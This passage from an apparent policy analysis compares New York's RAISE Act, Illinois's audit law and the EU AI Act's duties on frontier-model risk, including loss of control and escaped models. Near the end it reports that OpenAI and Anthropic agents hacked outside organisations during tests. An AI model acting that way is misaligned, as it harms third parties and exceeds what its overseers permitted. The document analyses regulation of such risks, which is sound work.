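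Investors may want evidence that a company is controlling risks that could lead to lawsuits or a forced shutdown. They can also sue over misleading statements, but US courts often dismiss claims based on vague assurances, known as "puffery". Promising "robust safety" therefore carries less legal risk for a company than promising 200 hours of testing, as it does under SB 53.

The act's ban on false statements has a similar weakness, since a vague statement is hard to prove false. The ban works better alongside the duty to publish risk assessments. A company that calls its safeguards effective while its own tests show they usually fail could be misleading the public, however loosely it wrote its framework. The ban also covers statements about managing catastrophic risk in general, so if OpenAI falsely claimed to have followed the Preparedness Framework, the state could act even if a court decided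 that the document was not OpenAI's legal framework.

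## New York and Illinois: a ban on unreasonable risk that was dropped, and a duty to be audited

New York's legislature passed a limit on risk that did not depend on the developer's own plan, then repealed it nine months later. Illinois has no such limit, but it requires an outside auditor to check whether each large developer follows its plan.

### The ban in the 2025 text

The central rule of the bill that New York lawmakers passed in June 2025, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was that a large developer could not deploy a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Before deployment, the developer also had to implement "appropriate safeguards" to prevent such a risk. The version that Governor Hochul signed in March 2026, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals both rules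 and takes its structure from California's SB 53.

| | 2025 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Harm threshold | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion, as in California |
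| Limit on risk | No deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Incidents to report | Includes stolen weights and failed controls, if they show an increased risk | Mostly events that have already hurt someone |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders | The Attorney General could seek them | No provision |

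Under the 2025 text, critical harm had to come from either chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or serious crimes by a model acting with "no meaningful human intervention". The casualty threshold was about twice California's, and the definition did not list a model evading control. In other ways it was wider than California's. The damage did not have to come from a single incident, so the state could have added up the losses from an unsupervised model's eight-month campaign against 300 companies. The crimes included any that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence, so arson would have counted.

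"Deploy" also had a wider meaning in the earlier text, covering a company's own use of a model except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. A company that thought a model too dangerous to sell could not have used it to write its own software. Under the 2026 text, a company deploys a model only when it makes the model available to someone else.

The invented company from earlier sections has a model that carries a one-in-200 yearly chance of a deadly attack. Suppose the attack would kill more than 100 people. Under the 2025 text, the Attorney General could have sued before any attack, seeking a penalty of up to $10 million and a court order to stop the release. SB 1047 would have allowed the court order at that stage, but it allowed the penalty only once there was harm or an imminent threat.

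The 2025 text would also have required developers to report more to the state. A developer would have had 72 hours to report an incident, such as a failure of its technical controls, that gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. This applied even if nobody had died, and there was no exception for events during a test. OpenAI would probably have had to report the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face under this rule, if the law covered models of that size. The 2026 text uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, so OpenAI could make the same argument in New York as in California, that it had nothing to report.

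### When someone else commits the attack

Most of the attacks that worried legislators would involve a person who decides to carry them out. The 2025 text had a special test for harm that an "intervening human actor" inflicted. Such harm counted against the developer only if all of these conditions held:

1. *Cause.* The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm.
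2. *Foreseeability.* The attacker's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities.
3. *Prevention.* Alternative design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

"Substantial factor" is a term from tort law for a cause that mattered, even if it was not the only one. Suppose a group tries to grow a pathogen, fails for six months, and succeeds after a model finds the mistake in its method. The model's help was a substantial factor. It probably would not have been if the model had only saved the group an afternoon of library research.

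The word "probable" in the foreseeability condition could have caused more trouble. An attack with a one-in-200 chance of happening each year is easy to foresee, but it isn't probable in the everyday sense. If "probable" meant "more likely than not", the ban would hardly ever have applied to misuse, since the chance of such an attack is only about 5% even over ten years. Courts have long used the similar phrase "natural and probable consequence" for results that a reasonable person would expect might follow, generally without asking whether the odds were better than even. A judge would have had good reason to read the New York text the same way, because the part about weapons would almost never apply if "probable" meant "more likely than not". But a developer's lawyers would have argued for that stricter meaning.

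The prevention condition resembles the test that many American courts apply to badly designed products, which asks whether the maker could have used a safer design. The condition works well when a developer has skipped an obvious filter, but much less well when nobody knows how to make the model safe. In that case, the developer could argue that no design, security measure or protocol would have stopped the attacker, so the harm doesn't count and the ban doesn't apply. Accepting this argument would have excused the most dangerous releases. The state's best answer is that holding a model back is itself a safety protocol, or that keeping the weights private is a security measure. That seems right, but the drafters could have avoided the argument by mentioning the option of not releasing the model.

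None of these conditions applied to harm that a model caused by itself.

### Who wanted the change, and why

According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal that was almost word for word California's SB 53, and treated it as a best offer. The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, at first refused. They eventually won back the 72-hour deadline and secured some stronger wording for the frameworks and a new state office. In exchange, they gave up the ban on unsafe releases and the spending test, which would have covered companies that have raised a lot of money but earn little. A start-up that had spent $400 million on training frontier models and earned $50 million a year would have had every duty in the 2025 text, but it needs no framework under the 2026 text.

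In a signing memorandum, Hochul objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Hochul also wanted the two states' rules to match, aiming for "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" (quoted in GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*).

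Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that technology lobbyists negotiated changes to the bill by arguing that uniform state laws would give companies certainty. Tech:NYC (2025), a New York industry group, welcomed the result as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy".

The sponsors saw it as a fight with companies that did not want strict rules. Their press release, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), accuses lobbyists and venture capitalists of spending millions to kill or weaken the bill. It also cites expert warnings that there may be little time left to make effective rules. Bores nonetheless presented the compromise as proof that SB 53 "is not the ceiling on AI safety".

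Hochul's complaint about specificity was fair, since the 2025 text did not explain what made a risk unreasonable or a safeguard appropriate. But lawmakers removed the limit on risk instead of making it more precise, and the 2026 text is more specific only about documents and deadlines.

The argument for uniformity is strong for paperwork, because a company gains nothing from writing two reports about the same incident in different formats. It is weaker for a limit on risk, because a company that meets the stricter state's limit also meets the laxer one's. The main drawback of a strict state limit is political. Few companies would build a separate model for New York, so one state would in effect decide what the whole country could use. A White House official made this point about state AI laws generally, writing that the most restrictive states "should not dictate national AI policy" (reported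 by Spangler (2026) in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). That is a reason to prefer a federal limit, but at the time Congress was not close to passing one.

New York's ban on unreasonable risk may, on a literal reading, have been in effect for eight days. Governor Hochul signed the 2025 text on 19 December 2025, and it was to take effect ninety days later, on 19 March 2026. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates her signature on the amendments to 27 March. The amendments moved the effective date to 1 January 2027, and nobody is known to have tried to enforce the ban during those eight days.

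### What New York still adds to California's law

Wiley describes New York's framework duty as using the same language as California's, but the wording differs slightly. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each of the ten topics, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them.

Because of the words "in detail", New York's Attorney General could argue that a framework promising only "appropriate" safeguards is itself a violation, since a large developer can face a penalty for failing to publish a "compliant" document. OpenAI's legal framework would be a good test case because it uses "appropriate" for its more dangerous tiers. Adding "in detail" does not address plans that are detailed but weak, such as the 50-question pathogen test described earlier.

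New York also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company can't delay the deadline by putting off its own conclusion. This is an improvement, but it applies to few events.

Section 1428 is the provision that looks most like a licence. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement with the state and paid its share of the oversight office's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, but nothing about the model or its dangers. The act gives the office no power to reject a filing because a model is unsafe. The office may fine a company $1,000 a day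 for not filing, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue above $500 million.

The 2026 text dropped the Attorney General's express power to seek court orders. But New York's Executive Law lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly or persistently breaking the law, and the RAISE Act preserves other legal duties and remedies. The Attorney General might be able to use that power against a company that kept operating without a filing or broke its framework month after month, but not against a dangerous release that broke no rule.

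The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is part of the Department of Financial Services. In September 2026 Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, a lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company. On 17 November Attorney General Letitia James created a separate unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register with DIGIT. California's emergency-services office receives reports but has no comparable power to make rules.

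### Could the office set a minimum level of safety?

Section 1429 probably does not let the office set a limit on risk. The office may adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". It may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", such as information after an incident or copies of the companies' frameworks, if it finds that doing so would "facilitate safety and transparency".

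DWT calls this authority broad, and it is broad for a disclosure law. An optimistic reader would stress the word "safety" and the legislature's finding that collective safety depends partly on developers taking due care. The department also has a record of strict rules, having required banks and insurers to meet cybersecurity standards for almost a decade.

A rule has to implement a provision of the act, and no provision of the 2026 text limits risk or requires a safeguard to work. The sentence that mentions safety allows only more reporting and publication. The Attorney General can sue over missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failures to follow a framework, but the act sets no penalty for breaking a rule about safeguards. The department's cybersecurity rules for banks rest on its separate powers over financial companies, which don't extend to AI developers as such.

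New York case law further weakens the argument. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health council's restrictions on indoor smoking. The council had a general power to protect public health, but the court held that it had made a policy choice that belonged to the legislature. One reason was that lawmakers had repeatedly considered such restrictions and failed to agree on them. The RAISE Act's history is worse for DIGIT, because lawmakers agreed on a limit and then repealed it.

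The office could still use the words "in detail" to require each framework to state the level of remaining risk above which the company will hold a model back, and how the company estimates that risk. Such a rule would implement the existing duty to describe how a developer reviews the adequacy of its safeguards. A company that set its limit at one in 10,000 a year but released a model whose risk it estimated at one in 200 would break its own framework and could face a penalty. Companies would still choose their own limits, so a company with a limit of one in 100 could lawfully release the same model. But New Yorkers could compare the limits, which no state law lets them do now.

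DIGIT could probably also require developers to report stolen weights or escaped models that haven't yet hurt anyone. These reports would plainly be "additional reporting", and the act expressly allows requirements beyond its list of incidents, even if a developer objects that the legislature chose a narrower list.

Anything stronger would need a new law, and Governor Hochul seems interested in one. In September she raised the idea of an AI "kill switch". In November she announced plans for a state centre to run independent tests of frontier models (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*), although the RAISE Act does not oblige developers to hand over models for testing. Two weeks later she said that AI regulation would be a key topic of the next State of the State address (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*).

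### How the Illinois audit works

California's lawmakers removed an audit requirement from SB 53, and New York's removed one from the RAISE Act before passing the 2025 text. The original New York bill would have made large developers hire outside auditors and report to the Attorney General every year, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois became the first state to enact such an audit requirement, in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

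The enacted Illinois law defines catastrophic risk in the same words as California's law, including the exclusions. It also uses California's weaker word "approaches" in the framework duty, and it has the same 72-hour deadline and penalties as New York's law.

1. *Start.* The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer if that is later. A frontier developer whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029 and would need an auditor from 1 April.
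2. *Choice of auditor.* The developer picks and pays the auditor, which must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
3. *Access.* The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies or notes.
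4. *Examination.* The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with section 10 of the act. That section covers the framework, the reports on new models, the summaries about internal use and the ban on false statements.
5. *Report.* The auditor describes whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls in detail. The lead auditor signs the report.
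6. *Publication.* Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

The audit is narrower than Levi and colleagues suggest when they describe it as covering compliance with the act's obligations. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in section 15, which is outside the audit's scope, so an auditor doesn't have to check whether the company reported everything it should have. A thorough auditor might still find an unreported incident, because the framework must cover how the company identifies and responds to incidents.

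The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until well after January 2028. It also gives the state no clear right to the full report. The Attorney General may ask for access to it "with redactions". Another provision keeps unredacted reports that the state holds out of public records, so the legislature evidently expected officials to obtain some of them, perhaps by subpoena.

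The weakest point is probably that each company hires its own auditor every year and can choose a different one the next year if it dislikes the report. Financial auditing has the same problem, and after the Enron scandal Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies and stopped those auditors from selling their clients many other services. Illinois has no inspector of AI auditors. It is also unclear whether its rule about financial interests stops a firm from auditing a developer to which it sells consulting, because the act does not define financial interests. The act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have such standards for company accounts, but frontier AI has none as settled.

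### What an auditor can conclude from the company's own plan

An Illinois auditor mainly checks a developer's conduct against the developer's own framework, whereas a financial auditor checks a company's accounts against rules that someone else wrote. The value of the Illinois audit therefore depends on what the developer commits to in its framework.

In the earlier example of a company that promised 200 hours of expert testing and did 180, an auditor could report the deviation, and the company would have to explain it publicly. Under SB 53, an outsider might never have learned of the missing 20 hours. At the company that promised only "appropriate" testing, the auditor would have nothing to measure against. The auditor could describe the company's internal controls as thin, but the recommendations the act requires are about how to comply better with section 10 and don't have to cover how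 to reduce the risk.

Many frameworks also leave the crucial decision to the company's judgement. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels. An auditor could check that the right committee met, that it saw the test results and that someone recorded the decision, which would catch a company that skipped its own process. But if the committee looked at a one-in-200 yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack and called it acceptable, the auditor could truthfully report that the company had complied.

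The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows where an audit would help most. OpenAI and its critics read the same entry in the Preparedness Framework differently, and no neutral person with access to the company's records published a view. An Illinois auditor would have to take a position on such a question, or at least explain the ambiguity. But the auditor could do this only for the document that counts as the company's framework under the act, and the legal framework OpenAI published in May 2026 omits the disputed requirement.

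Investors or customers may take a clean audit to mean that a model is safe, when it shows only that the company followed its own plan. The act makes this misreading a little less likely by requiring the report to describe the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed.

A company faces a penalty under the act if it fails to have an audit done or if it breaks its framework. An unfavourable audit is not itself a violation, but a report of a material deviation would give the Attorney General most of the evidence needed to show that the company broke its framework.

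The New York and Illinois laws could work better together than separately. A large developer will probably publish a single framework that covers every state, so if New York's officials insist on detail, auditors in Illinois will have more specific commitments to check. The company would still decide how much risk remains, but it would have a harder time keeping its plan vague.

### A similar definition used to limit liability

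Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, uses its definition of critical harm to protect developers. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February 2026, and it has not become law. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), defines critical harm much as New York's 2025 text did: 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon or through crimes by an unsupervised model.

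The bill would protect a developer from liability for a critical harm unless the developer had caused it intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would normally have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report at release. It could instead agree to follow the EU's safety requirements or let a federal agency test its models. The bill set no minimum standard for the protocol's safeguards.

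The protection would have excused ordinary carelessness only in the largest disasters, so a developer could owe less after a worse disaster. It is hard to think of a good reason for this. Suppose a developer follows a weak protocol and carelessly releases a dangerous model, which a terrorist uses in an attack that does little property damage. If the attack kills 80 people and injures nobody else, their families could sue the developer for negligence. If it kills 120, the harm counts as "critical" and the families would lose that claim.

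The bill would have given developers a much stronger incentive to follow their protocols before release than SB 315's $1 million penalty, because a developer that broke its protocol risked losing its protection against claims worth billions of dollars. But it would also have encouraged developers to write protocols that are easy to follow. And because the condition covered only the period before release, a company that promised to monitor its users and later stopped could have kept its protection unless it acted recklessly.

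SB 315 does not change negligence law. A developer in Illinois can pass every audit and still lose a lawsuit brought by people its model helped injure, and the plaintiffs could use the published audit reports as evidence of what the company knew.

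## The EU AI Act: a duty to mitigate, with the acceptable level left to the developer

Unlike any of the American state laws, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to mitigate the risks their models pose, regardless of what they commit to in their own plans. But the Act doesn't set a maximum level of risk, and the Code of Practice, which most of the leading developers have signed, lets each developer decide what level is acceptable.

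### What makes a risk systemic

The Act calls the dangers it addresses "systemic risk". The definition is in Article 3(65), which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* reproduces on the advocacy group's website about the Act. A risk is systemic if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
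3. It can spread at scale "across the value chain", which means from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

The Act's definition of systemic risk sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of financial damage. A cyberattack that destroys $900 million of property and hurts nobody falls below the American harm threshold, but the risk of such an attack could still be systemic. The risk of a fraud made up of many small thefts could also be systemic, because the Act doesn't require the losses to come from a single incident.

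The Act separately defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. It sets no number for either, but a provider (the Act's word for a developer) must consider both.

The Act covers more than physical disasters because it includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. Suppose thousands of European employers screen job applicants with products built on one model, and the model marks down people with foreign names. The Act could cover this, because the bias harms a fundamental right and spreads through the products built on the model. California's definition would not apply, since nobody is physically hurt and no property is lost.

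Even so, this example might fail the first condition. The Act's preamble defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 111*). Much weaker models are biased too, so the provider could argue that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter call the first condition the core of the definition.

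Read literally, the condition could exclude a risk once ordinary models also pose it. Suppose that only three models can help a novice make a pathogen today, and that forty ordinary models can do it in two years. The danger would have grown, but it would no longer be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A court would probably avoid that result, because the law would stop covering the danger as it spread.

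Such a broad definition also makes a numerical limit harder to write. Legislators could set a maximum yearly chance of an attack that kills 50 people, but it is unclear what would count as harm to society as a whole. This may partly explain why the Act has no numerical limit, though legislators could have set one for weapons alone.

### Which models the duty covers

Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American figure. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a provider can try to rebut this presumption by submitting arguments to the European Commission, the EU's executive, that its model poses no systemic risk.

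The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. California has no such power, so a dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 operations, as Anthropic's Mythos may have been, is not subject to SB 53's main duties but could still be subject to the EU's.

The Act also has no revenue test. A start-up with no revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations would have the full set of duties in the EU if it offered the model there, but none in California.

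The safety chapter's drafters worried that the threshold of 10^25 operations was becoming too low. They had assumed the duties would apply to between five and 15 providers, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. The Commission can change it by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act did not change the threshold.

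### How far must a provider mitigate?

The central duty is in Article 55, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. Providers must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including risks from a model's development, sale and use. They must also test their models, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

To mitigate a risk is to make the harm less likely or less severe, but the article doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough. With its filters installed, the invented company's model from earlier sections carries a one-in-200 yearly chance of a deadly attack. If the chance was one in 50 without them, the company has cut the risk by three quarters, which is mitigation in the ordinary sense of the word. A cut from one in 50 to one in 51 would also reduce the risk, but legislators can hardly have meant that to be enough.

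A more sensible reading is that the measures must be proportionate to the risk. EU courts interpret a duty in light of its purpose, and proportionality is a general principle of EU law. On this reading, Article 55 works much like the duty of reasonable care in SB 1047. A provider would have to take a cheap precaution that greatly reduces a grave risk, even if its own plan didn't mention it. No US state law currently requires this.

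A company might take every proportionate precaution and still be left with a one-in-200 chance of catastrophe. SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risk would have let the state argue that such a model must stay off the market. The EU could argue that holding the model back is a way to mitigate the risk, but the wording of Article 93, on the Commission's powers, makes that argument harder. It lists mitigation measures separately from restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, which suggests the drafters saw withdrawal as something more than mitigation.

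Other parts of the Act describe the result that safeguards must achieve. For "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, Article 9 requires measures that leave only risk "judged to be acceptable". The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (July 2026) amended the Act to ban certain systems that can produce sexual images of real people without their consent. If a system can foreseeably and reproducibly produce such images, its provider may sell it only with "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" them.

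Neither provision contains a number, but each gives a regulator a standard for testing the safeguards. Strangely, the Act is more definite about fake nude images than about help with biological weapons. A provider's lawyers would argue that the legislators deliberately did not say in Article 55 how far risk must be reduced. That argument is reasonable but not decisive, since negotiators added the rules on general-purpose models late and may not have matched them to the rest of the text.

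### The risks in the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary guide to how providers can meet their duties under the Act. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies and civil society. Its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, lists four risks that every provider of a model with systemic risk must assess.

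| Risk | What the Code covers | Nearest item in California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing such a weapon |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | A model evading the control of its developer or user |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including by making them much easier for malicious actors | Only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight |
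| Harmful manipulation | Enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers | None |

The entry on cyber offence also covers attacks that people direct with a model's help, which are the largest omission from the California definition.

The list is a minimum, and a provider must also look for other systemic risks. The Code's examples include major accidents, damage to democratic processes, concentration of power and harm to non-human welfare. When enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission's summary of the risks listed the four in the table plus threats to fundamental rights (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

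### From a risk to a decision

The Code then takes a provider through a sequence that ends in a decision about whether to go ahead with the model.

1. *Analyse the risk.* The provider writes scenarios of how the harm could come about, tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a range of percentages or a label such as "moderate".
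2. *Define risk tiers.* For each of the four listed risks, the provider sets measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.
3. *Set acceptance criteria.* The provider describes how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justifies that method.
4. *Leave a safety margin.* The provider allows for the ways in which its assessment might be wrong.
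5. *Decide.* The provider goes ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, withhold or recall the model as necessary, and assess the risks again.
6. *Report.* By the time of release, the provider sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable. (It may send an interim report and take up to 15 more business days over the full one.)

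The tiers are capability thresholds, like those in the companies' existing plans. The acceptance criteria serve as an acceptable-risk level, but each company writes its own.

The safety margin can change whether a model passes. Suppose a provider will accept a yearly chance of catastrophe of up to one in 1,000, and its best estimate for a new model is one in 2,000. Without a margin, the model passes. But under the Code, the margin must account for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. If earlier estimates were up to five times too low, the true chance could be one in 400, and the provider would have to hold the model back. The margin must also allow for tests that failed to draw out a model's full abilities and for safeguards that someone might get around. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but doesn't specify its size.

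Few providers are likely to state their criteria as a yearly probability, because the Code lets them use other measures. A provider might decide that biological risk is acceptable if its filters block 95% of prohibited requests in testing. Like xAI's conditions for release, this criterion would set a required test score without limiting the risk itself.

The duty to justify the criteria is therefore the most important addition to what the American states require. The provider has to explain to the AI Office how a 95% block rate ensures that the risk is acceptable, so it has to connect a test score to a chance of harm. In California, a company can publish the same criterion and only has to show that it applied it.

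This requirement is somewhat circular, because the provider must show that its criteria keep the risk acceptable, and the Code defines "acceptable" only through those criteria. The AI Office could reject a justification that was careless or left out known dangers. It would have much more difficulty rejecting a careful justification for a limit of one in 200, because neither the Act nor the Code sets a stricter limit.

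The Code limits how far a company can justify its practices by pointing to those of its competitors. It requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, and it defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, meaning what providers generally accept. If every company tested its filters for only a week, one that did the same could still fall short. This is close to the rule in *The T.J. Hooper*, the case of the tugs without radios. But the standard mostly covers methods, and a company can measure a risk with excellent methods and still accept too much of it.

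This depends on officials who can tell a good justification from a bad one. When the Code came out, the chairs and vice-chairs who had drafted the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and to pay much more for technical staff. They praised its existing staff but warned that they were few.

Under the Code, the AI Office gets the framework and the reports unredacted, apart from cuts that national security law requires. The public gets summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate the risk. In California, the public documents are the main evidence. An outside group such as the Midas Project would have less evidence under the Code alone, although a company that sells in both places has to publish the California documents anyway.

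Officials should also hear about incidents sooner under the Code than under SB 53. Providers that follow the Code report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved. SB 53 requires a company to report such a theft only if it leads to death or injury.

### Signatories, and everyone else

Twenty-one organisations had signed the whole Code by September 2026, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not listed as signatories. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign because it thought the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

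Article 55 also binds these companies. A provider that doesn't follow the Code or a recognised technical standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess, according to the text of the article reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. It must show that it assesses and mitigates systemic risk, but it has not agreed to the Code's rule against going ahead when risk is unacceptable. The Commission would probably still use the Code as a yardstick. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

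Signing the Code gives providers limited legal protection. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act (the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*), and the preamble to the July 2026 amendments confirms that codes give no presumption of compliance. The Commission has nonetheless accepted this Code as an adequate way for providers to show that they comply.

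A signatory that breaks the Code does not automatically break the law. The Commission can fine a provider for infringing the Act, so it would have to show that the provider had failed to assess or mitigate a systemic risk. In California, by contrast, a developer violates the law by breaking its own framework, whatever the underlying risk. A vague framework therefore protects a company less in Europe, because a company that keeps every promise in its framework but leaves out an obvious safeguard may still have failed to mitigate the risk.

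The July 2026 amendments also removed one way of making the Code compulsory. The original Act let the Commission approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU, which might have bound companies like Meta to the rule against proceeding. The new text requires the Commission only to assess whether a code is adequate and publish its assessment. The Commission can still write common rules if there is no adequate code, but it has already found this one adequate. Setting a binding risk limit for every provider would probably require amending the Act again.

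### What the Commission can do

The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. (Models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.) It now has powers over the providers of general-purpose models that no American state has:

- *Information.* It can demand documents, and fine a provider for giving incomplete or misleading answers.
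- *Evaluation.* It can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the provider to give them access.
- *Measures.* It can require a provider to mitigate a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it. It can also have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- *Fines.* It can fine a provider that infringes the Act intentionally or negligently, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

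A company with $2 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to $60 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. A fine that large could cost more than delaying a release. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million.

The Commission's power to require measures is the closest the Act comes to a limit on risk. Even if a provider has met its own criteria for acceptable risk and submitted a careful justification, the Commission can demand stronger safeguards or a recall if its tests show that the model helps novices produce a pathogen. But the Commission has to find the danger first, and it has to act model by model, usually after release. It would also have to defend its decision before the EU's courts without a stated risk level to point to.

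The July 2026 amendments gave the AI Office further powers, including the right to enter business premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. These powers apply to AI systems, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model. They don't appear to extend to the duty to mitigate systemic risk, which concerns the models themselves.

### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

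The Commission first used its new powers to request information from some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests in September 2026 without naming the developers (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026).

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked outside organisations during tests that summer. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Office asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. It asked, for example, whether the models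 run in environments they can't break out of.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations and could open them that month, though it might not decide until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not announced any finding that either company broke the law.

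People disagree about whether the Act applies to the two incidents. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models at that stage. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore doesn't cover either incident, because both happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

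The exemption covers only what happens before a model is on the EU market. It is therefore a serious obstacle if the companies were only testing unreleased models, but much weaker if any of the models was already on the market. Internal use may also matter, because the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as being on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Purely internal uses are excepted, but not for models with systemic risk. A company already using such a model for everyday work in a European office could find it hard to claim that the model was still only a research project.

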